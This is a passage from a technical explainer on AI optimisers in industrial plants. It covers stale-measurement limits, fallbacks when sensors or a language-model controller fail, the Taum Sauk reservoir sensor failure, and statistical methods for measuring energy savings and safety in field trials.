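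None of the three signals reliably reveals a frozen or drifting thermometer. Comparing its reading with the rest of the plant works better. If the chillers have been off for 10 minutes and the measured water temperature has not risen, something is wrong with the reading. Repeated values alone are weak evidence of a fault, because a working thermometer with a resolution of 0.1 °C may send 7.0 °C for an hour in steady conditions. It is better to check whether the reading changes after an event that should affect it, such as a change of setpoint.

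### How old a reading may be

The switching point of 8.9 °C allowed 5 minutes until the next check and 6 minutes for the chillers to restart, with the water warming by up to 0.1 °C a minute. If the newest reading is already d minutes old, the water may have been warming for that time as well. Control must therefore revert at

10 − 0.1 × (5 + 6 + d) = 8.9 − 0.1 × d

The same condition gives the oldest acceptable age for a reading of T:

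d ≤ (10 − T) / 0.1 − 11

At 8.5 °C this is 15 − 11 = 4 minutes, and at 7 °C it is 30 − 11 = 19 minutes. The result holds even if the optimiser has raised the setpoint since the reading, because the water can warm by at most 0.1 °C a minute with the chillers off.

| Assumptions | Oldest acceptable reading at 8.5 °C | Oldest acceptable reading at 7 °C |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 4 minutes | 19 minutes |
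| The rule checks every minute | 8 minutes | 23 minutes |
| The thermometer may read 0.3 °C low | 1 minute | 16 minutes |
| Heat load is low, so the water warms half as fast | 19 minutes | 49 minutes |

If a new reading normally arrives with each 5-minute check, the plant must revert after one missed reading at 8.5 °C, but at 7 °C it can miss three in a row without reverting.

One fixed timeout cannot suit readings of both 7 °C and 8.5 °C. With a timeout of 10 minutes, the optimiser could stay in control using a 10-minute-old reading of 8.5 °C. If the chillers had stopped just after that reading, the water could warm for 21 minutes (10 before this check, 5 before the next and 6 during the restart) and reach 10.6 °C. A timeout of 4 minutes would be safe at both temperatures but needlessly strict at 7 °C. With that timeout, if 1% of readings went missing at random, the plant would revert about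 three times a day, although almost none of those gaps would matter.

The calculation also depends on the clocks. If the thermometer's clock is 3 minutes fast, a 7-minute-old reading appears to be 4 minutes old.

### Five responses to a lost measurement

| Response, mildest first | Safe if |
|---|---|
| Hold the last value | The value is younger than the age limit for the plant's current state |
| Estimate it from other measurements | The estimate's worst error fits within the margin |
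| Run without that variable | No limit depends on it, and engineers have tested the optimiser without it |
| Freeze the setpoints | The current setpoint stays safe until someone acts, and the loops below still have their measurements |
| Revert | The fallback controller does not need the lost measurement |

Holding the last value is harmless for an optimiser that uses it briefly, but it can be dangerous inside a regulatory loop. If the jacketed reactor's temperature reading sticks 2 °C too low, the integral term closes the cooling valve by 2.5 percentage points every minute, so a valve that starts 60% open shuts completely in 24 minutes.

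Many control systems therefore respond to a bad measurement by switching the loop to manual and leaving the valve where it is, instead of holding the last reading. *A complex DCS quandary* (2024), in the trade magazine *Control*, describes how this nearly burnt a heater that ran on refinery gas. During a start-up, the temperature rose above the top of the instrument's scale. The control system treated the reading as bad and held the fuel at its last level, which kept the temperature rising. Nobody noticed that the loop had switched to manual.

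The measurement failed because the heater was too hot, so the data was lost just when the heater was dangerous. An off-scale reading still shows that either the heater is very hot or the sensor has broken. Reducing the fuel is safe in both cases, although it disrupts production if only the sensor is at fault. Newer instruments can often measure accurately beyond their configured scale, but many controllers treat such readings as unreliable unless an engineer has changed a default setting.

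Predictive controllers can estimate a missing measurement because they already predict each measurement from a model of the plant. Industrial versions usually correct these predictions by adding the latest gap between measurement and prediction. If the model predicted 7.8 °C and the thermometer read 8 °C, the correction is 0.2 °C. If the next reading is missing and the model predicts 7.9 °C, the controller uses 8.1 °C. Qin and Badgwell's survey describes two leading products that do this for measurements classed as noncritical but switch off at once if a critical one fails. One of them stops controlling a noncritical variable if its measurement is missing for too long.

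The accuracy of such an estimate depends on the model's other inputs. If a chiller trips and the controller receives no signal of it, the model keeps predicting about 8.1 °C while the water warms. Without a signal that the chillers are running, the controller should therefore use an estimate for no longer than it would use a held value.

A controller can run without a measurement that only improves the savings, such as outdoor humidity. But a neural network needs a number for every input, and if a program replaces a missing temperature with zero, the network treats it as 0 °C. Engineers have to choose a neutral value or train a second version without that input. Optimisers with fewer inputs need less of this work. The BCOOLER team limited the controller to 50 of the 176 available measurements to improve learning. This also left fewer sensors whose failure could affect a decision.

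Whether freezing the setpoint or reverting to the old rules works depends on where the fault is. If only the link to the optimiser's server has failed, the chillers' own loops still have their thermometers, so freezing the setpoint works for a while. The freeze needs a time limit, because a setpoint of 8.5 °C that suited a mild night may be wrong by noon. If the thermometer itself has failed, the loops can't use it either, so freezing the setpoint does not help, and neither does reverting to the old rules if they use the same thermometer. The invented plant would then need a fallback that works without it, such as running every chiller at a fixed power, which would use more electricity.

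CISA and its partner agencies recommend setting thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for instance when an AI system's outputs fall below performance or safety limits. Missing inputs should have their own thresholds, because bad data can take time to show up in the outputs.

### When a language model does not answer

A language model often runs on a provider's servers, so the plant can lose the model's decisions as well as its own measurements. If a request timed out or the connection dropped, Rosenthal's program stopped and marked that cycle as failed, without retrying or switching to another model. If a reply did not have the required format, the program returned it to the model with an explanation, at most twice in a cycle. After that it sent the last accepted target again, or ended the run if there was none.

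These rules suit an experiment because they ensure that every decision in the data comes from the exact model under test. In a working plant, however, a program that stops leaves the setpoint where it was, with nothing to choose the next one. A missing decision is less urgent than a missing temperature, because the switching rule runs on the DCS and still receives temperature readings. The invented plant could keep its setpoint for one or two missed decisions while retrying, then return to the old rules. Rosenthal's refusal to switch models is sensible for a plant too, because nobody would have tested the substitute there. Even the same model can behave differently on another host. Rosenthal asked the provider to turn off the model's reasoning step, and the provider's software did not do so.

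The program should also reject a malformed reply instead of repairing it. If the model returns "85", perhaps because it dropped a decimal point, a gate that trims proposals to the permitted range would turn it into 8.5 °C, the warmest setting allowed. Trimming is reasonable for a value slightly outside the range, but one as far outside as 85 is more likely to be an error.

A late reply may look normal but rest on old data. The data's age counts from the moment the program read the thermometer, so it includes the time the model takes to answer. The slowest language-model planner that Vyas and Mercangöz tested took almost 7 minutes on average, longer than the invented plant's decision interval. The gate should check any reply against a fresh reading, and the program should discard replies that arrive after the next decision is due.

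### What BCOOLER's engineers found

Before training BCOOLER, the team examined the first site's records with Trane. They found missing data, physically implausible readings, sudden jumps, sensors stuck at one value, and sensors whose units differed from those in the constraints. They recalculated some values or inferred them from other variables, and removed unrepairable data from the training set. The resulting checklist made the same work at the second site much quicker.

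Similar faults appeared in live operation, and automatic checks caught many of them. If a measurement was missing from the current 5-minute window, the program used an earlier value from a configurable look-back period, provided the gap was small. This is the first response in the table above, with a fixed age limit. For a measurement that matters to safety, the age limit should get shorter as the plant approaches its constraint.

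BCOOLER also learned to compensate for a mismatch of about 2 °F (1.1 °C) between the chillers' thermometers and the one in the supply pipe. It set the chillers to 8.3 °C when the pipe's limit was 7.2 °C. Luo and colleagues list this among the improvements that BCOOLER discovered, and it saved energy. Whether it was safe depends partly on which thermometer was wrong. BCOOLER matched the pipe's thermometer because that reading determined whether it had broken the constraint. If that thermometer was faulty, the water was really at about 8.3 °C, and BCOOLER was running the building above its limit while the pipe's reading stayed within it.

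Recalibration is the other danger. If a technician corrects the chillers' thermometers, a setpoint of 8.3 °C suddenly produces 8.3 °C in the pipe, 1.1 °C above the limit. This is realistic, since Luo and colleagues show a large jump in one chiller's readings after someone recalibrated its sensors. The team retrained the model every day on all the data collected so far. A day adds about 300 examples and a month about 10,000, so if the recalibration came after a month of operation, the first day of data from the corrected thermometers would be only about 3% of the total. The model might adjust sooner if its other inputs revealed the change, but this is not guaranteed. BCOOLER would lose control if it broke a constraint by more than the tolerable amount, which limits the harm but does not prevent the violation.

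Keeping the correction outside the learned model is safer. When only one chiller is running, its thermometer and the one in the pipe measure nearly the same water, so engineers can calculate the offset directly. Two sensors in slightly different places may still never match exactly. After a recalibration, engineers can reset that one number and correct the old training data. An offset stored only in a network's weights is much harder to find and change. Until the correction is complete, the plant should run on the old rules.

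### The Taum Sauk reservoir

Taum Sauk, a power plant in Missouri, pumps water up to a mountaintop reservoir when demand for electricity is low and releases it through turbines when demand is high. Early on 14 December 2005, the pumps overfilled the reservoir. Water ran over the wall and eroded the rock embankment beneath it, and the reservoir emptied within about 25 minutes. The flood destroyed a park superintendent's home. The plant had no optimiser, so the case is evidence only about sensors and the people who relied on them. *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), by staff of the US energy regulator FERC, gives the most detailed account.

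In 2004 the owner, AmerenUE, had lined the reservoir to reduce leaks and installed new level sensors. Three pressure sensors sat near the bottom in a plastic pipe and measured the weight of the water above them. To avoid piercing the new liner, the installers held the pipe with cables fixed only at the top and bottom instead of bolting it down. The pipe began to bow sideways and pulled the sensors upwards, so they had less water above them and read too low.

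On 25 September 2005, wind from the remains of a hurricane drove waves over the wall. Two days later, staff found the water within four inches of the top, took one of the three sensors out of the average, and added 0.4 feet to the reading. In early October they discovered the bowed pipe and lowered the automatic stop for the pumps by 2 feet. They designed a stronger mounting but did not plan to install it until the following spring. Until then, they compared the reading with a visual gauge once a week.

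These adjustments compensated for an error that was still growing. The wall had settled unevenly over the years, so the heights below are relative to its lowest point.

| | Height relative to the lowest point of the wall |
|---|---|
| Automatic stop before October | 1 foot below |
| Automatic stop from October | 3 feet below |
| Reading when the last pump stopped | 3.3 feet below |
| Estimated true water level | 0.7 feet above |
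| Lower backup probe | 0.4 feet above |
| Upper backup probe | 0.7 feet above |

An operator at a remote control centre stopped the last pump by hand, shortly before it would have stopped automatically. The operator and the automatic stop relied on the same reading, which was 4 feet too low.

The backup was two probes meant to stop the pumps when water touched them. Both worked in tests after the accident. They had originally been about a foot below the lowest point of the wall, but staff had raised them, apparently so that waves would not stop the pumps unnecessarily. Staff had also added a 60-second delay and changed the program so that both probes had to be wet. According to FERC's staff, if the lower probe alone had been enough to stop the pumps and the delay had been 10 seconds, the pumps would have stopped earlier. That would have kept more than 3 inches of water from going over the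 wall, though some would still have gone over.

The three pressure sensors at Taum Sauk shared one pipe, so they all rose together and their average had the same error. If they had been in separate places and only one had risen by 4 feet, the average would have been 1.3 feet too low and the middle reading would still have been correct. When the sensors disagreed in September, comparing them did not reveal the true level either. Staff removed the one that read a foot higher than the other two, but by their own estimate the water was 0.4 feet above what those two showed, an error that leads to overfilling.

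The probes worked on a different principle and had their own pipe, so they still worked when the pressure sensors moved, but staff had in practice disabled them by moving them and changing their logic. Their physical independence did not help because the same organisation could adjust both systems. FERC's staff found no formal process for reviewing or testing changes to the control program.

The best independent check on the reservoir sensors was a gauge at the power station that measured the pressure in the water tunnel. *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006), the report of the regulator's independent panel, found that this gauge had indicated a level 4.2 feet higher than the sensors on the morning before the accident. No automatic system compared the two. The gauge was less precise than the sensors and usable only while the water was still, and the difference between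 their readings had changed with the water temperature over the summer. Staff who noticed a gap would therefore have had a harmless explanation for it, much as Enbridge's staff did at Marshall.

The level readings could also have been checked against the pumping. Late on 13 December, with both pumps running, the reading stayed flat for about 12 minutes when it should have risen by about 2 feet. Hendron and colleagues think the sensors were rising at about the same rate as the water. The control system recorded how fast the level changed but had no alarm for an implausible rate. Such an alarm could have sounded almost six hours before the wall failed. It would probably also have sounded on earlier days, because the readings had been erratic since August.

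By then the company knew that the sensors had come loose. Staff of Missouri's utility regulator called the accident "entirely avoidable" for that reason, according to Water Power Magazine. Lowering the automatic stop by 2 feet would have been a reasonable way to gain a few days for a repair. But it could work for the whole winter only if the pipe stopped moving, and weekly gauge checks could not confirm that it had.

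## Measuring the effect of automated changes

The *effect* of the optimiser on the invented cooling plant's electricity use is the difference between what the plant used and what it would have used over the same period without the optimiser. A lower bill after the optimiser starts shows only the first amount. No meter records the second, because the plant was running with the optimiser. The Efficiency Valuation Organization (EVO) publishes a protocol for checking energy savings. Its *Generally Accepted M&V Principles* (2018), where M&V stands for measurement and verification, starts from the problem that savings cannot be measured directly because they are an absence of consumption.

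The *baseline* is an estimate of what would have happened without the automated change. A company can take it from a similar line that keeps the old control, calculate it from the plant's own past data, or measure it by switching the same plant back and forth between the old and new control.

### A control line

Suppose a chemical company puts an optimiser on one of two similar distillation columns and leaves the other, the *control line*, under the old control system. Over the next three months, steam use falls by 10% on the column with the optimiser and by 5% on the control line. Something else, perhaps milder weather, apparently lowered steam use on both columns, so the optimiser accounts for about 5 percentage points of the fall. Without it, the first column would have used 95 units of steam for every 100 it used before. It used 90, so the optimiser saved 5 of those 95 units, or 5.3%.

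This assumes that both columns would have changed by the same percentage. Langner, Kovačević and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evaluation of model predictive control and fuzzy logic control*, could check that assumption unusually well because they heated three architecturally identical buildings in Karlsruhe side by side, using conventional control in one, MPC in another and graded if-then rules in the third. Nobody lived in the buildings, and in one experiment motors opened the windows and doors in all three at the same times.

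For a few days, Langner and colleagues gave all three buildings identical settings. Two used almost the same amount of energy, but the third used 5.1% less than the first. They think the other two buildings sheltered the third from a strong westerly wind. On nearly windless days the differences stayed below 1%. Energy use in identical buildings under identical control can therefore differ by as much as the credit in the steam example.

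The wind was much weaker during the main experiments, in which MPC cut heating costs by 7.8 to 33.4% and the if-then rules cut them by 4.4 to 8.6%. The upper end of the MPC range is far too large to be due to wind, but the savings from the if-then rules are close enough to 5% that the check matters. A company with two columns should likewise run both under the old control for a while first, to learn how much they differ under the same control.

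The two lines must also not affect each other. If both columns draw on the same waste heat, the optimiser may save steam partly by taking more of that heat. Suppose each column normally uses 100 units of steam, and the optimiser cuts steam use by 5% on its own column but raises it by 3% on the control line. The comparison shows a difference of 8 points, but the company has saved only 2 units out of 200. Operators may also learn from the optimiser, as Google's did from their AI's recommendations. If they apply those lessons to the control line, the comparison understates the optimiser's effect.

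### A modelled baseline

Most plants have no twin, so engineers often compare a plant with its own past. The standard calculation is

savings = baseline energy − energy used since the change ± adjustments

where the adjustments allow for differences in conditions such as weather and production. In the invented cooling plant, an engineer might fit a line to a year of daily records from before the optimiser:

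E = 400 + 60 × T

Here E is the day's electricity use in kWh and T is the average outdoor temperature in °C. In September, at an average of 20 °C, the plant used 1,600 kWh a day. The optimiser started on 1 October, and that month, at an average of 15 °C, the plant used 1,170 kWh a day, 27% less than in September. The line predicts 1,300 kWh a day at 15 °C, so cooler weather accounts for 300 kWh of the 430 kWh drop. The optimiser accounts for the other 130 kWh, which is 10% of the predicted use.

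EVO's International Performance Measurement and Verification Protocol (IPMVP) and Guideline 14 from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, both set out how to measure these effects properly. EVO announced the current core edition of IPMVP in *Release of the New IPMVP Core Concepts 2022* (2022) after a five-year review. The 2023 edition of Guideline 14, *Measurement of Energy, Demand, and Water Savings*, covers industrial sites as well as buildings, and ASHRAE approved an addendum to it in October 2025.

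The baseline has to cover the conditions the plant will meet later. EVO says this typically takes a full year of monthly data for a whole building whose energy use depends on the weather, though hourly or daily data may capture a full operating cycle sooner. A line fitted to data between 5 and 25 °C is a poor guide to energy use at 32 °C, when chillers work less efficiently. The NSW Government's *Measurement and Verification Guide* (Australia, 2023) therefore includes steps for finding the range of conditions a model covers and for testing the model on other baseline data.

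A model of energy use can pass the usual tests and still be too imprecise to detect a small saving. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Guidance on M&V 2.0 savings claims* (2019) suggests accepting a model if it explains more than 70% of the variation in energy use and its typical error is below 25% of average use. If a model's daily errors are typically 25%, they average out to 25 / √30 = 4.6% over 30 days at best. The 95% margin on the month's savings is then about ±9 points, too wide to distinguish a real saving of 5% from zero. After a full year the margin could shrink to about ±2.6 points, if the errors on different days are unrelated.

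### A switchback test

In a *switchback test*, one plant alternates between the optimiser and the old controller on a schedule fixed in advance. Because the test compares the plant with itself, a hot week or a dirty heat exchanger affects both controllers about equally.

The main problem is *carry-over*, when one controller leaves the plant in a state that affects the other's results. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) traces the first formal discussion of it to Cochran in 1939, when such trials were mostly agricultural. In the invented plant, the optimiser leaves the water at 8.5 °C, and the old rules have to use electricity to cool it to 7 °C. At the next switch, the optimiser starts with cold water and can let it warm up while the chillers do less. Suppose the plant really uses 2,400 kWh a day under the rules and 2,160 under the optimiser, a saving of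 10%. If each switch shifts 30 kWh of recorded use from the optimiser to the rules, the trial records 2,430 and 2,130, a saving of 12.3%.

The usual remedy for the after-effects of a switch is to discard the data from a *burn-in* period following it. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) works out how much this helps when the after-effects fade steadily. Without a burn-in, the error of a simple comparison shrinks no faster than 1/∛T, where T is the length of the trial, so halving the error takes at least eight times as much data. With a suitable burn-in, it takes only a little more than four times as much.

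A 2-hour burn-in after each switch discards about 8% of the data if the plant switches once a day, and half if it switches every 4 hours. Switching too rarely also wastes information. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) gives the extreme example of an after-effect that lasts one minute in a trial that can change treatment only once an hour. In real plants, the choice of interval also depends on factors such as the wear on chillers that start and stop more often.

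A regular schedule can also coincide with another cycle in the plant, such as a cleaning crew that comes every second day. Randomising the schedule reduces that risk, and *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) makes the random length of each spell part of the design. A company with two similar lines can combine both designs by running the optimiser on one line while the other keeps the old rules, then swapping the two.

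### BCOOLER's field trial

The trial of BCOOLER by DeepMind, Google and Trane is the best-documented switchback test of a learned optimiser among the deployments described here. One site was a chiller plant that cooled several university buildings, and the other was a commercial complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. BCOOLER and Trane's rules alternated daily for three months at each site, so each ran at every hour of the day and, over two weeks, on every day of the week. Luo and colleagues discarded the 2 hours after each handover as a burn-in period.

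Alternation alone does not guarantee equal conditions, so they also sorted the remaining hours into groups by outdoor temperature and building load. They compared the two controllers only within each group, then averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each. Invented numbers show why this matters:

| Conditions | Share of the optimiser's hours | Share of the rules' hours | kWh per hour, optimiser | kWh per hour, rules |
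|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool, low load | 60% | 40% | 200 | 230 |
| Hot, high load | 40% | 60% | 480 | 500 |

Averaged over all the hours each one ran, the optimiser uses 312 kWh an hour and the rules use 392, an apparent saving of 20%. Within the two groups, the optimiser saves 13% and 4%. If the plant spends equal time in each group, the average of the two percentages is 8.5%, but total energy use falls by only 6.8%, because the larger percentage saving is in the group where the plant uses less energy. The report of a matched trial should therefore state which of these two figures it gives.

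BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than Trane's rules at one site and 13% less at the other, while meeting the limits on measurements about as often. The team had retuned the rules beforehand, which made them harder to beat, and Luo and colleagues think the saving against an average plant would probably be larger. That is plausible, but part of the larger saving would come from retuning, which needs no AI. If retuning saved 5% and BCOOLER then saved 9% of what remained, a comparison with the untuned plant would show a 13.6% saving, and it would be easy to attribute all of it to BCOOLER.

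The percentages come from a trial that ran in the seasons between cold and hot weather. BCOOLER saved less when it was hot and the load was high, perhaps because equipment near full capacity leaves the controller fewer choices, so a site with long hot summers should expect smaller savings over a full year. The savings also grew during the trial. Luo and colleagues suggest that BCOOLER learned from more data, that software fixes helped, or that autumn weather left more room for improvement, but the trial cannot separate these causes. Because the controller changed during the trial, each percentage is an average over different versions of it.

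### Google and Evonik compared with their own past

Google's data-centre results are larger but come from a weaker comparison. Gamble and Gao reported a 12% improvement when the AI first took direct control, rising to around 30% nine months later. They compared the electrical power used per ton of cooling (about 3.5 kilowatts of heat removed) with the record from before AI control.

Dividing electricity use by the amount of cooling adjusts for changes in load, which Luo and colleagues describe as relatively stable in Google's data centres. It does not adjust for the weather, since cooling takes less electricity per ton when the air outside is cold, whichever controller is used. It also does not separate the AI's effect from that of other improvements made in the same months.

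The chart behind these figures plots trailing twelve-month performance from September 2017 to July 2018. If the early points included months from before the launch, some of the rise would reflect those months dropping out of the average. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to the growth in training data from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Ordinary drift would rarely produce a 30% improvement, so a substantial saving is likely, but its size and growth are much less certain than BCOOLER's savings of 9% and 13%.

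Evonik's optimiser only makes recommendations, so its effect includes how operators respond to them. In a paper of October 2026, as reported by Chemical Processing, Evonik's researchers associated a dashboard introduced in late 2024 with an average 6% reduction in daily steam use in 1-butene distillation. The company's own article of 16 November reports a fall of around 6% in *specific* steam use, normally the steam used per tonne of product, and of more than 8.8% in CO₂ emissions.

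Neither account names the baseline period or mentions a comparison column without the dashboard. If a column made 6% less product in the second period, its daily steam use could fall by about 6% with no drop in specific use, the steam used per tonne of product. If steam were the only source of the CO₂ and emissions per tonne of steam had not changed, CO₂ and steam use would have fallen by the same percentage. The larger fall in CO₂ suggests that something else changed too, or that the two figures cover different equipment. Evonik also forecasts a long-term potential of 9 to 18%.

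Several ordinary causes, such as a richer feedstock or a cleaner heat exchanger, could produce a 6% fall. The dashboard may well have caused the whole fall, because operators had been running such columns with wide safety margins. A switchback test that hides the recommendations in alternate weeks would settle the question cheaply.

### Three days at the Darmstadt factory

The Technical University of Darmstadt has a research factory with its own heating network, in which two gas-fired units produce heat and electricity together, a boiler provides more heat, and tanks store some of it. Engineers trained a reinforcement-learning controller on a simulator of the network and then let it run the real one. Every 3 minutes it chose among three settings for each unit, the boiler and a storage tank. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, published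 in 2026, compares it with the factory's rules:

| Measure | Rules, 90 simulated days | Learned controller, 90 simulated days | Rules, 3 real days | Learned controller, 3 real days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost, cents per kWh | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature, °C | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Average run of a heat-and-power unit, hours | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
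| CO₂, grams per kWh | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |

The learned controller cut costs by 18% in simulation. On the real network, costs were nearly 4% higher than under rule-based control and the temperature shortfall was three times as large, with only the CO₂ figure improving.

The factory's fallback depends on the temperature in the middle of a buffer tank between the heat producers and the users. If that temperature leaves the range of 45 to 85 °C during production, or 40 to 85 °C when the network only heats the building, the rules take over until it is back in range. The simple controls that move the valves and pumps run throughout.

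This fallback prevents gross failures but not poor service. In production, the target at the top of the tank is 70 °C, so the top can stay several degrees too cool without the middle approaching 45 °C. The published results omit the number of interventions, so the share of control handled by the rules is unknown.

Three days of real runs can expose a large fault, and the tripled shortfall looks like one. They also cast serious doubt on the 18% saving, because the simulator had predicted a fall of 1.6 cents and the real network showed a rise of 0.3 cents. The researchers controlled heat and electricity demand during the real runs, so the comparison is better than one between three ordinary days.

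Three days is too short a test to establish that the learned controller costs 0.3 cents more. The researchers could not make the storage tanks start at the same temperatures in each run. Suppose a tank holds 10 cubic metres of water and starts one run 10 °C warmer than the other. It then holds about 116 kWh of extra heat. If the network delivers 1,000 kWh a day, that is 3.9% of the heat delivered in three days, about the size of the difference in cost, but only 0.13% of the heat delivered in 90 days. Dividing costs by energy makes runs of different lengths comparable, but it may not remove this advantage. A three-day test also misses the weekly pattern of demand and prices, which the engineers had chosen a seven-day training period to cover.

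The *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System* contains the experiment data, including runs of a predictive controller and a market-based one, so others can re-examine the results.

### Savings that come from something else

*Maintenance.* Companies often service a plant when they install an optimiser, since the engineers are there anyway. If cleaning the invented plant's chillers cuts electricity use by 4% in the week the optimiser starts, and the optimiser saves 6% of the remainder, a before-and-after comparison gives a saving of 9.8%. Engineers have to estimate the effect of the cleaning separately and subtract it, a step known in the measurement guides as a non-routine adjustment. Gradual fouling raises electricity use and can hide a real saving.

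Managers tend to look for a remedy after a poor month, which can make the remedy seem more effective than it is. Suppose a column's monthly steam use varies randomly around 100 units with a standard deviation of 5. The worst of 12 months will average about 108. If the company installs an optimiser after that month and compares that month with the next, it should expect steam use to fall from 108 to 100, or 7.4%, even if the optimiser does nothing. Using a full year as the baseline largely removes this error. Comparisons with a control line can have the same error if the company gives the optimiser to whichever line has just done worse.

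Counting only the hours when the optimiser was on overstates the saving for the whole plant. If an optimiser saves 10% while it is in control, and those hours account for 80% of the plant's energy use, the plant saves 8%. The 10% may also overstate how well the optimiser performs in general if the plant reverts to rule-based control in difficult conditions, because the average then comes mostly from easy hours.

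Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested two controllers for about a month each in an Indiana house with a heat pump. They excluded days with communication problems or less than 20 hours of control, leaving 23 days for each controller. They estimated that the reinforcement learning controller saved 20.9% (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 38.4%). If it saved nothing on the roughly 7 excluded days, its saving over the whole month would be about 16%.

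An automated controller can save energy by providing less. Part of that 20.9% saving came from a colder house. The average indoor temperature was 18.3 °C under the learned controller and 19.9 °C under ordinary control, and the occupants reported discomfort three times. When Mulayim and colleagues compared energy use at equal differences between indoor and outdoor temperature, the saving fell to 8.0%. The predictive controller kept the house at 19.1 °C, and its saving fell from 18.1% to 11.3% on the same comparison. Either way of counting can be right, depending on whether the occupants would have accepted a lower thermostat setting anyway. The equivalent in a factory is saving steam by making a less pure product.

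Measuring within too narrow a boundary can exaggerate a saving. EVO distinguishes between metering only the equipment that changed and metering the whole site. BCOOLER sometimes ran its cooling towers harder so that the chillers could run more efficiently, which saved energy overall, but a meter on the chillers alone would have exaggerated the saving. If the invented plant's chillers save 200 kWh a day with warmer water, but the pumps use 80 kWh more because they have to move more of it, the real saving is 120 kWh. The 40% steam cut at Yokkaichi may have the same problem, because its baseline may cover only part of the column's steam.

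The choice of design determines which of these errors remain:

| Source of error | Control line | Switchback test | Modelled baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather and load | Removed if both lines respond alike | Mostly removed over many switches | Removed as far as the model is right |
| Maintenance during the trial | Removed if both lines get it | Mostly removed | Remains unless engineers adjust for it |
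| Start after a bad spell | Remains if the worse line gets the optimiser | Removed | Remains if the baseline is short |
| Carry-over | Usually small | Remains without a burn-in | Usually small |
| Counting only the hours on | Remains | Remains | Remains |

No design corrects the last error, but it's the easiest to avoid, because the company can report the saving over all hours next to the saving while the optimiser was on.

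The choice of baseline can matter as much as any of these errors. Langner and colleagues cite a field experiment in a house where blocking the heating during the evening price peak achieved 66% of the savings from predictive control. If the old rules are poor, a trial against them mostly measures how poor they are, and a simple fix might be the better choice.

### How many days are enough

A trial with 90 daily readings seems to provide 90 pieces of information, but a hot day usually follows a hot day, so each reading partly repeats the one before. Suppose the correlation between successive days is 0.5, between days two apart 0.25, and so on, halving each time. The variance of the average is then larger than for independent readings by a factor of

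1 + 2 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 1 + 2 × 1 = 3

Ninety such readings therefore determine an average about as well as 90 / 3 = 30 independent ones. For a correlation of r between successive days, the general formula is

n × (1 − r) / (1 + r)

If daily energy use varies by 10% around its average, the 95% margin is about ±3.6 points, instead of the ±2.1 points that 90 independent readings would give.

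Engineers can estimate r by correlating the baseline model's error in each period with its error in the period before, as the US Bonneville Power Administration's *M&V Glossary Reference Guide* describes. Hourly readings do not solve the problem, because neighbouring hours are even more alike than neighbouring days. BCOOLER controlled each site for roughly 1,000 hours that counted, but those hours provide less information than 1,000 independent readings would.

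The same correlation helps in a switchback test. If today resembles yesterday, the difference between them says more about the change of controller and less about the weather. With 90 days, a correlation of 0.5 and the same 10% variation, the margins on the optimiser's effect are:

| Schedule | 95% margin on the saving |
|---|---|
| 45 days of the old rules, then 45 days of the optimiser | About ±7 points |
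| Alternating every day | About ±2.4 points |

The two schedules use the same plant for the same number of days. A true saving of 9% would be barely distinguishable from zero under the first schedule but clear under the second. The calculation assumes no carry-over and does not adjust for weather. Adjusting for weather would narrow both margins, especially for the single block.

The company should also fix the trial's end date in advance. Estimated savings move up and down over time, so a team that can stop whenever the estimate looks good will tend to report a high one.

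### What to report besides savings

A trial long enough to measure electricity savings can be far too short to measure accident risk. In a 90-day switchback test, the optimiser controls the hypothetical plant for 45 days. If no accidents occur in that time, the upper 95% confidence limit on the accident rate is 3 divided by 45 days, or about 24 accidents a year. Showing directly, at the same confidence, that accidents happen less than once in 200 years would take 600 years without one.

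Even demands on the trip system are too rare to show a change in 45 days. If running close to the limit raises their rate from 0.1 to 0.5 a year, as in the earlier calculation, there is still a 94% chance of seeing none in that time. A report that the optimiser saved 9% "with no safety incidents" therefore gives almost no evidence about safety.

Events that happen more often can give earlier warning, and a company should report them for both controllers:

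| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Limit violations | How far and for how long each limit was exceeded | A plain count treats a brief violation like a long one |
| Reversions | Number, cause and duration, with planned ones listed separately | Automatic return can make them easy to overlook |
| Alarms | Number per operator, and how many needed action | The number falls if someone raises an alarm limit |
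| Operator interventions | Takeovers and changed setpoints, with reasons | The number falls if operators stop paying attention |
| Equipment wear | Starts per day and average running time | The damage may appear only years later |
| Trip demands | Every one, with its cause | Too rare for a short trial |

Langner and colleagues measure discomfort as the size of each temperature violation multiplied by its duration, and the same method suits plant limits. In the invented plant, ten one-minute excursions to 0.1 °C above the 9 °C alarm limit total 1 degree-minute, while one half-hour excursion to 9.8 °C totals 24. Counting the excursions would make the first case look ten times as bad as the second.

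Equipment wear should be reported alongside savings because an optimiser may cut costs by increasing wear. In the Darmstadt simulation, costs fell by 18%, but the average run of the heat-and-power units also fell, from 15.6 to 4.4 hours. That is still above the manufacturer's minimum of 3 hours, but it means about three and a half times as many starts for the same running time. On the real network the running times were nearly equal, so the simulated increase in wear did not carry over either.

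A trial can detect a change in frequent events more easily than a change in rare ones. Suppose the optimiser doubles the rate of limit violations, and each controller runs for 45 days. If the old rules cause one violation a day, the expected counts are about 45 and 90, a difference that chance is very unlikely to produce. If the old rules cause one a week, the expected counts are about 6 and 13, and chance could produce that difference fairly easily. For weekly events, the company should keep recording after the savings trial ends, and keep some periods under the old rules for comparison. The scheduled switchovers that test the fallback can also provide these periods.
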